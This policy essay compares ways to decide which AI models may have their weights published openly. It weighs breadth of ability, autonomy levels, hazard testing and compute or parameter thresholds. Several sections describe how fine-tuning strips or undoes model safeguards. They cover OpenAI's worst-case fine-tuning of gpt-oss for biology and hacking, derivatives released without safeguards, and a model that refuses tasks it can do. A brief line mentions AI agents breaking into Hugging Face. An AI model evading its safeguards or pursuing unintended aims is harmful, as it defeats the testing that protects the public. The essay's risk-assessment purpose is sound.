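In practice, the method mostly separated strong models from weak ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chatbot by ordinary standards, averaged 2.30, while OpenAI's later o1 averaged 5.33. The researchers suggest that a pass mark of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and they name GPT-4o as one that qualifies, but in their table it averages 3.90. A strict cut-off at 4.0 would also classify a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as general (4.13) but not Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (3.73).

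They would like to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking a level 5 question directly would take around 100,000 people, so the top of the scale, where regulators would most want accurate measurements, would depend on extrapolation.

### Autonomy as a second axis

Autonomy and breadth are separate properties. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone for an hour but only cleans floors, while a chatbot that can discuss almost anything may do nothing until someone types a question. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction, so they give it its own axis in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

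Their five levels describe finished systems, and the same weights can be part of a system at any of them. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model in its accounts department:

- **Level 0:** A clerk pastes in an invoice, and the model drafts a reply to the supplier.
- **Level 1:** The model looks up the order in the company's database once the clerk confirms.
- **Level 2:** It works through a month of invoices but stops for approval before each payment.
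- **Level 3:** It pays suppliers by itself for weeks.
- **Level 4:** It rents extra servers and starts more agents to clear a backlog.

Differences in autonomy come from the software and permissions around the weights. A planning loop feeds the model's last output back into its next input, so it can continue without a person. Tools let it search a database or send money. Permissions include its passwords, its spending limit and the points where a person has to approve an action. The company that uses the model controls all of these, so the developer can't set the level of autonomy when it publishes the weights.

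Tools complicate the measurement of breadth too. A model with web search or a calculator can do tasks it couldn't do alone. Burden and colleagues want assessors to specify the tools in advance and give every model the same ones. Assessors could test autonomy similarly, by putting each model into a standard agent program with generous permissions and recording the highest level of autonomy at which it worked reliably.

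A score given to a model's weights could go out of date. If someone wrote better agent software a year later, the published model could become more autonomous without any change to its weights.

Autonomy still depends partly on the weights. A model that loses track of its task after ten steps can't run an accounts department, whatever the company allows it to do. So it makes sense for a release rule to test whether a model can sustain long tasks. But such a test treats autonomy as another measure of ability, and the models that do well on it will probably be the capable general-purpose ones that a generality criterion would keep closed anyway.

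### Hard cases

A law firm might fine-tune an open general-purpose model on contracts and court judgments, or a hospital might do the same with medical records. The resulting model has a specialised name and market but may still be general. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that modifications can narrow the range of tasks a model does competently, but did not investigate how much modification this takes. An assessor would have to test the legal model on tasks outside law, such as writing a program, planning a journey or explaining some chemistry. If it still did these well, it would be a general-purpose model with extra legal training.

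The European Commission has a rule for who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, but it doesn't sort models by breadth or autonomy. A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the cut-off would be 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ FLOP would use a thousandth of that. If the original developer did the same fine-tuning, the Commission would treat the legal version as a later stage of the same model.

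This rule is useful for deciding who has to do the paperwork, but it measures the effort put into modifying a model, and a small amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour a lot. Measuring the change directly would be better for deciding whether to publish weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the ability scores of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. A legal model that had become much worse at everything except law might count as narrow, although more fine-tuning might restore the lost abilities.

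It seems reasonable to treat a coding model as general unless tests show otherwise, even though it writes only code. The European Commission counts code as text, so a large coding model meets the indicative test, and none of the examples of exempt models is a coding model. The developer of such a model would have to argue that programming is a narrow set of tasks, which would be difficult because people write programs to keep accounts, control machinery and analyse genomes. Programming also draws on all four abilities that Burden and colleagues chose, since a programmer has to find the relevant lines, understand the request, form abstractions and reason logically. A coding model is also an obvious basis for an agent because agents often act by writing and running commands.

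A small general chatbot will attempt almost anything but may do little of it well. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's eight reference models have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training them took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold of 10²³ FLOP falls within this range of ordinary small models, so two chatbots that seem equally useful could end up on different sides of it.

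The Act requires a general-purpose model to perform its tasks competently, so a weak chatbot can fall outside the definition. The Commission gives the example of a language model trained with 10²² FLOP that isn't general-purpose because it can't competently do a wide range of tasks. But small models keep improving. Burden and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.85, above GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rule strict enough to have kept GPT-3.5 Turbo closed would also keep the much smaller DeepSeek model closed, along with many of the cheap models that people most want to run themselves. A generality criterion therefore also needs a minimum level of ability, below which a model can be open however broad it is.

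### Narrow by training or by packaging

An airline's customer-service assistant that only discusses flights may be narrow only in its packaging, with an instruction and a filter keeping a general-purpose model on topic. A bird identifier is narrow because of its training, so its weights can't draft a letter or write a program whatever software someone puts around them.

While the airline or its supplier hosts the model, customers can use it only with the airline's instruction and filter in place. If the supplier published the weights, anyone could run the general-purpose model without them. A regulator who assessed only the airline's flight assistant could therefore let a leading general-purpose model into the open tier.

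The European Commission avoids this mistake by attaching duties to the model as well as the product. When a company offers a chatbot or phone app in the EU that uses its own general-purpose model, the Commission considers the model to be on the market too. If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, but another company sells a product there that contains it, the second company takes on the duties for the model.

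Early in their procedure, Burden and colleagues exclude any model that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks, whether in text, in speech or through examples. This simple check would exclude a chess engine. The airline's underlying model would go on to the full assessment if the assessors tested it without the packaging.

They also mention that cryptographic checks might one day confine a general-purpose model to a particular system, such as one robot. The packaging would be much harder to remove, and the developer could perhaps sell the robot without giving buyers a general assistant. But the model would not be open-weight, because buyers couldn't run it on other machines or adapt it to other work. If the developer published an unlocked copy of the weights, the robot's narrowness would no longer offer any protection.

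## Sorting by the harm a model could enable

A hazard criterion sorts models by the worst harm they could enable, however broad or narrow they are. Assessors test each model for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, or acting alone in ways that people might struggle to stop. If the model stays below a stated level on every test, the developer can publish the weights, even if it is a general model.

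One such level is "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could manage without it.

Nobody can directly measure the harm a model could enable, because the experiment would involve helping novices to make a weapon. Testers use harmless tasks instead, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or solving puzzles from hacking competitions. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, point out that a good score on the hacking tests doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but a poor score strongly suggests that it lacks skills an attack would need. This makes the tests useful for deciding whether to release a model,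 since the developer wants to show that it lacks dangerous abilities. But a poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to do well.

### Amodei's call for universal testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the clearest recent version of the hazard criterion in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The open letter defending downloadable models followed. Google and OpenAI eventually signed it, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

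In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He would instead require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. He also spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

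Testing both open and closed models prevents companies from avoiding scrutiny by choosing one form of release. But the same score shouldn't always lead to the same decision. If two models are equally good at finding ways into a bank's network, it might be reasonable to offer one to vetted customers through hosted access but not to release the other openly. Amodei acknowledges that open models are harder to control, but he doesn't specify what score a model must stay below or what should happen to one that fails.

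The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. Amodei's tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, but failing one would probably hurt an open developer more, because a closed developer might be able to add filters and still sell access.

According to Amodei, the open letter claims that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus using widely available materials, whereas defending against the virus would take years even in a best case such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

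If he is right, the permitted level should probably be stricter for biology than for cyber operations, because companies can often repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. But his argument depends on how much of an attack a model could supply. The Centre for Future Generations recommends guarding the physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more rigorously. If such measures worked, a model with the same knowledge would be less hazardous and might be safe to publish.

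Amodei presents the balance between attack and defence as a question for testing. Tests can show whether a model helps with a step in making a weapon, but not how quickly a government would distribute a vaccine, which also affects that balance. He also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Testing what a model could become

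Until recently, developers of open models often estimated a model's danger by how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the version the developer released. A hazard criterion depends on what a model can do, and a model may refuse a request it is able to carry out.

In their own tests, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version OpenAI had trained to comply did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%. An assessor who saw only the first result would have learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge of biology.

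Other people soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning models for ordinary purposes made them less safe, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

An assessor therefore has to test derivatives (altered versions of the released model) as well as the original. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Someone still has to decide what range is reasonable, because an amateur with a laptop, a criminal group with a few thousand dollars and a government laboratory could make very different derivatives of the same model.

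A model's tier could depend on which attackers the regulator worries about. A regulator that worries only about amateurs might allow the open release of a model that a well-funded group could make dangerous. If it worries about governments, it might keep nearly every model closed, even though a capable government could train its own. It seems sensible to concentrate on attackers who can modify a good model but can't build one, because open release makes the most difference to them.

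Better training data or agent software could also make next year's derivatives more dangerous than today's, so a careful rule would leave a margin between the most dangerous derivative testers could make and the prohibited level.

The results of alignment tests are particularly hard to extend to modified copies of a model. If a model shows no sign of pursuing unintended aims, that is useful evidence about the version the developer tested. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so the result might not hold for a copy that someone else has trained to act differently.

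### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer two questions before it published gpt-oss in August 2025:

- Could attackers fine-tune the model until it reached High in biology and chemistry, or in cyber operations?
- Would publishing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a model above High might add almost no risk if a rival had already published an equally capable one.

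Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained one version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as they could make it in biology, and another to be as capable as they could make it at hacking. They did not release either version.

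They compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with three leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, although they didn't run all three on every test. They also compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. If an altered version did worse than o3, OpenAI could infer that it was below High too.

In biology, the derivative beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them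 substantially.

The hacking derivative did worse than o3 on every cyber test. In simulated computer networks, which required a sequence of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. The extra training barely helped because most failures came from working poorly as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's safety advisory group decided that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company published it.

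This was a much better test than counting refusals, but Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If so, gpt-oss was a smaller advance than it looked, which strengthens the argument that its marginal risk was small. But the same omission means the study can't show how dangerous open models already were.

The absolute result depends on whether OpenAI was right about o3 and whether the researchers found something close to the most dangerous derivative. They admit that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that better agent software might have improved the scores. They also left out self-improvement, the framework's third category, because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

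The cyber results became outdated especially quickly. Wallace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the best models struggled to complete complex attacks, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a year. The researchers expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

The Centre for Future Generations criticises OpenAI for making the decision under its own framework, without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing but had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI had paid for expensive testing that its competitors could skip, so regulators who want developers to keep doing such testing have good reason to make it mandatory.

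### Narrow models that design biology

Biological design models work with molecules such as DNA or proteins. Most can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a rule based on breadth would tend to put them in the open tier. Scientists use them to find disease-causing mutations and design drugs, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an earlier assessment of 57 state-of-the-art tools by RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. Almost half of the tools therefore needed more scrutiny than they would get under a rule that treats narrow models as safe. The proportion is likely to be lower among biology models in general, because the assessment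 covered only state-of-the-art tools.

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with Nvidia and trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. It can predict the effects of mutations and propose new genetic sequences. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it distinguished harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Arc published the weights, code and training data.

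Whether Evo 2 is narrow depends on the comparison. One of its developers credits it with a "generalist understanding of the tree of life", and it can do many tasks within genetics, but it can't explain a tax form. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the version with 40 billion parameters took

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is more than 20 times the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. But Evo 2 produces genetic sequences rather than language or pictures, so it doesn't meet the Commission's indicative test.

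To guard against misuse, Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and Arc announced that the model would not give productive answers about them. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on the governance of such models, notes that this exclusion weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined whether the exclusion would hold if people modified the model. It held fairly well in some settings and poorly in others, and they found signs that the model contained some relevant knowledge despite the missing data. They concluded that developers shouldn't rely on exclusion alone. They tested only the smaller version of Evo 2 and didn't show that anyone could use it to make a working virus, but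 their results mean that an assessor can't infer the hazard of an open biological model just from a list of what its developers left out.

Most developers of biological models do less than Arc did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, surveyed 1,196 biology models from September 2024 onwards and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. The survey included frontier language models, 95% of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. In an earlier and more selective Epoch dataset of over 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3%. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

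Many of these models may be harmless, so a lack of safeguards isn't always a failure. The lack of risk assessments is more worrying. Only 2.5% of the models in the newer survey had a documented one, and for most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether safeguards were unnecessary or the developers never checked. Epoch relied mainly on AI tools to extract this information from papers, though staff checked every entry that reported safeguards. Epoch did not assess whether those safeguards worked.

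Universities produce most publicly documented biology models, which creates a problem for the exemptions Amodei supports. If regulators exempted models with weak general abilities, or university models as a group, they would miss many of the narrow tools that a hazard criterion is supposed to catch. An exemption would have to depend on what a model can do in a dangerous field, and finding that out already requires some testing.

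### Leaving knowledge out of a general model

Developers could also make a general model less hazardous before release by removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, to compare models trained on certain biological texts with models that were not.

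They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking.
2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The second stage is optional. The strictest version of the filter skipped it and removed everything the first stage had flagged. This was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

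The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, and they did not noticeably lose ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted modification much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The filtered models still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over previous methods.

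Filtering the training data seems more robust because the model never learns the material. Suppression after training often leaves the knowledge in the weights, where further training can restore access to it. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters for open releases because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons and could undo the suppression unintentionally.

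Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of these models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could afford more computing. They think the scarcity of good data might be a bigger obstacle, because experts spent over $200,000 on the fairly harmless materials used in such research.

A filtered model can also use facts it never learned if someone supplies them with a question, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a dangerous document through a search engine could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. But it could still help by explaining the document. None of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

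OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves less. The company removed some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same cuts, so a model can evidently learn a lot from half the data. The two studies used different models and tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

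Filtering is best suited to precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues found it less reliable against general tendencies such as producing toxic text. It would probably also be harder to use against hacking, because ordinary programming requires many of the same skills. O'Brien and colleagues' results don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model, because they tested small models trained on much less data. In his 2026 statement, Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on another promising approach, modular training, but he gives no results.

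O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. Under tiered openness, the developer might publish the filtered weights and keep the database behind structured access, so that a vaccine researcher could use both. Whether to release the weights openly would then depend on how hard it was for others to assemble their own database.

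### Where breadth and hazard disagree

The two criteria can be combined in a grid, with a real model as an example of each kind:

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Whisper, which turns speech into text | Evo 2, provisionally |
| **General** | gpt-oss-120b, on the evidence of 2025 | ChatGPT Agent |

Whisper offers little help to someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Evo 2's place in the high-hazard category is the most debatable. It is there because its developers' attempt to keep it out only partly worked and the possible harm is severe. Nobody has shown that it would reach a level like OpenAI's High, though that level is a poor fit for a model that can't give a novice instructions.

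A generality criterion and a hazard criterion agree about Whisper and ChatGPT Agent but give opposite verdicts on the other two models. There are also two simple ways to combine them:

| Rule | Whisper | gpt-oss-120b | Evo 2 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close general models | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Close high-hazard models | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Close models that are general or high-hazard | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
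| Close models that are both general and high-hazard | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

Closing every model that is either general or high-hazard is the most cautious option, but it would make OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss pointless, since gpt-oss is a general model and no result could have allowed its release. Closing only models that are both general and high-hazard avoids this problem, but it would let a developer publish a dangerous biological tool because the tool is narrow.

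A better combination would base a model's tier on its hazard and the amount of testing on its breadth. A developer could publish a bird identifier after briefly checking that it was narrow and unrelated to any dangerous field. A model for designing viruses would need biology experts to test it and its derivatives, but there would be little need for cybersecurity tests. A general-purpose model would need the full set of tests, because nobody could rule out a dangerous ability in advance.

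This would take fewer resources than testing everything equally, though assessors would still have to consider what other AI systems were available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that general agents and specialised biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. A design model may need an expert to operate it today, but a capable agent might do some of that work for a novice. A fair test of Evo 2 would therefore include how well the best available agents could use it.

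## Numerical thresholds and how they drift

Nobody can run a full set of hazard tests on every model that someone wants to publish, so regulators look for a number that is easier to obtain and roughly tracks what a model can do, such as the amount of computing used to train it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why such a number works at all. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is exact, so the paper calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Estimating the risk directly would be better in principle, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes such estimates as still highly unreliable. Capability tests are a middle option that tracks risk better than compute does but takes more work.

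Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences. They would use compute to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, and would base restrictions mostly on the test results. A rule that kept weights private because of a single number would go well beyond their proposal.

Five numbers come up most often:

| Measure | What it counts | When it becomes available | Who can check it |
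|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training | Before training, as an estimate | The developer, and any cloud company that rented out the chips |
| Parameter count | The numbers that make up the model | When the developer chooses the design | Anyone, once the weights are public |
| Benchmark score | Correct answers on a standard test | After training | Anyone with access to the model |
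| Leaderboard rank | Position among rival models | After someone has compared the models | Anyone, but leaderboards disagree |
| Time behind the frontier | Months since the best models reached the same level | After tests of this model and the leading ones | Anyone with dated scores, but only for models the public knows about |

### Training compute

Compute is the only one of the five that outsiders can verify before a model exists. Developers have to plan large training runs carefully because the chips are expensive, and a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 53,000 chips for a week. They estimate that this would cost around $7 million, on optimistic assumptions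 about rental prices, so a high threshold spares most small developers.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that these thresholds are likely to fail. She headed a research group at Cohere, a model developer with an interest in the outcome, but her examples are easy to check. Nobody has justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other figure, and different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. For example, each extra language takes more training, so a multilingual model could cross the threshold without being better than its rivals in any one language.

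Specialised biological models generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a compute threshold set for general-purpose models would leave nearly all of them in the open tier. A 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one protein model used six times that much compute but did not appear much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

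She also objects that compute doesn't show whether a model has had safety training. This matters less for open weights, because users can remove the safety training.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think it is tolerable in a first filter. If the filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests. Under tiered openness, the same mistake could keep the model's weights private permanently, so Hooker's objections are stronger there than in the debate she was writing for.

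People also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would include only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but leading developers have since come to rely on further training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI says in a newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that there is too little public data on this stage to work out a trend.

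### Parameter count

Parameter counts are harder to misreport for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can count them. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), China's draft export rules of October 2026 cover any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or ranks among the world's best. Four Chinese models exceed the parameter threshold, but none exceeds the compute threshold. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

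The two measures disagree because many Chinese developers use a sparse design called a mixture of experts. Such a model sends each piece of text through only a small part of the network. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time, going by its name. If its developer had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the usual estimate would give

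6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the same size on the same data. It would probably also be more capable, so parameter count may overstate the sparse model's capability even if compute understates it.

Parameter counts also mislead when models differ in age or quality. Hooker mentions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A size limit could therefore keep a large, obsolete model closed while letting its developer openly release a smaller and better successor.

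### Scores, ranks and months

A benchmark measures ability more directly, but developers soon build models that answer nearly every question. After that, the test can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

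score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could estimate all the values together and compare models that had never taken the same test.

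On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and the later GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66. A threshold just below GPT-4 would have covered only leading systems at first, but would later have covered a cheap everyday model too. The scale also reduces each model to one number, which can hide uneven abilities. Some of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test involving images. A model could therefore score below a general threshold while being unusually good at the one thing a regulator worries about.

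A model's rank can also change while the model stays the same, and it depends on who does the ranking. China's draft refers to the global top ten in overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls, safety or training efficiency, among other things, without naming a ranking body. Read literally, it could restrict a model for being one of the ten safest. Small differences can also change a model's rank. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year. First and tenth place were thus about four months of progress apart.

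At the same rate, a model that scores 0.55 units below the best one is about a year behind it. A rule could allow open release only after such a delay, whatever the measured lag of open models at the time. But a model that is a year behind on average might be only a few months behind at hacking. Outsiders also can't see the models that companies use internally, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

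### The drift of a compute line

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g each year. A model as capable as today's 10²⁵ FLOP model will then need

10²⁵ / gᵗ FLOP

after t years:

| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, training the equivalent model after three years would take less than even the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign of generality. A developer who stayed just under 10²⁵ FLOP could by then build a model that would take 27 times as much compute with today's methods if g is 3, or 216 times as much if g is 6.

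The lower rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, and the 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

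The higher rate comes from the 2025 study with the common scale. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family were built with the same methods. The study attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. The central estimate was sixfold a year, but the range was 1 to 50, mostly because the three families gave different results. Llama 2 implied a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

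More recent work has not narrowed this down much. Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10, probably between 2 and 50, and finds that published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how its author averaged the trends.

Uncertainty about g compounds quickly. The three-year figure is 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP with g = 2 but only 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with g = 50, which a single A100 could perform in about three days. It is hard to believe that anyone will train the equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP model with so little compute by 2029, so the highest rates probably can't last.

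There is also good reason to doubt that g is constant. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with an older type of language model. In tiny training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements tested made training only about eight times more efficient. The gains were far larger in bigger runs, and most came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this pattern holds, a compute line might stay accurate for years and then become obsolete after a single invention. Small developers would also benefit less than the formula suggests. But the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimates for real models rely on a long extrapolation.

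### Fixed, scheduled and relative lines

While efficiency improves, developers are also using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models, even as the models below it became more capable.

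A legislature could instead schedule the line to fall each year, or tie it to the frontier. To compare the three approaches, suppose that the largest training run today takes 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold a year, that g is 3, and that each rule begins by allowing open release up to 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years:

| Rule | Line, in FLOP | FLOP needed today for an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
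| Fixed | 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Falls threefold each year | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| One tenth of the largest run | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |

The fixed line is the simplest to plan around, but it gradually opens models stronger than any that the legislature considered.

The scheduled line holds capability steady only if the legislature guesses g correctly. If g is actually 6, the rule would allow models about eight times stronger, measured in today's compute, than intended. If g is 2, it would close models that it had originally allowed. The schedule would also lower the line to a level that many more developers can afford. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $260,000, so the rule could restrict universities and start-ups, including some whose models were weak because they used old methods. Heim and Koessler therefore see efficiency gains as an argument for raising a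 threshold as well as for lowering it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the extreme case of a falling compute threshold. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would probably be unable to enforce any compute threshold. He is discussing limits on training, but a release rule based on compute would have the same problem.

Hooker prefers relative thresholds, partly because nobody has to keep revising them. She suggests ranking models on an index of several measures and examining the top 5 to 10%. The European Union similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. This is a sensible way to choose which models to audit, because it always selects the year's most capable models.

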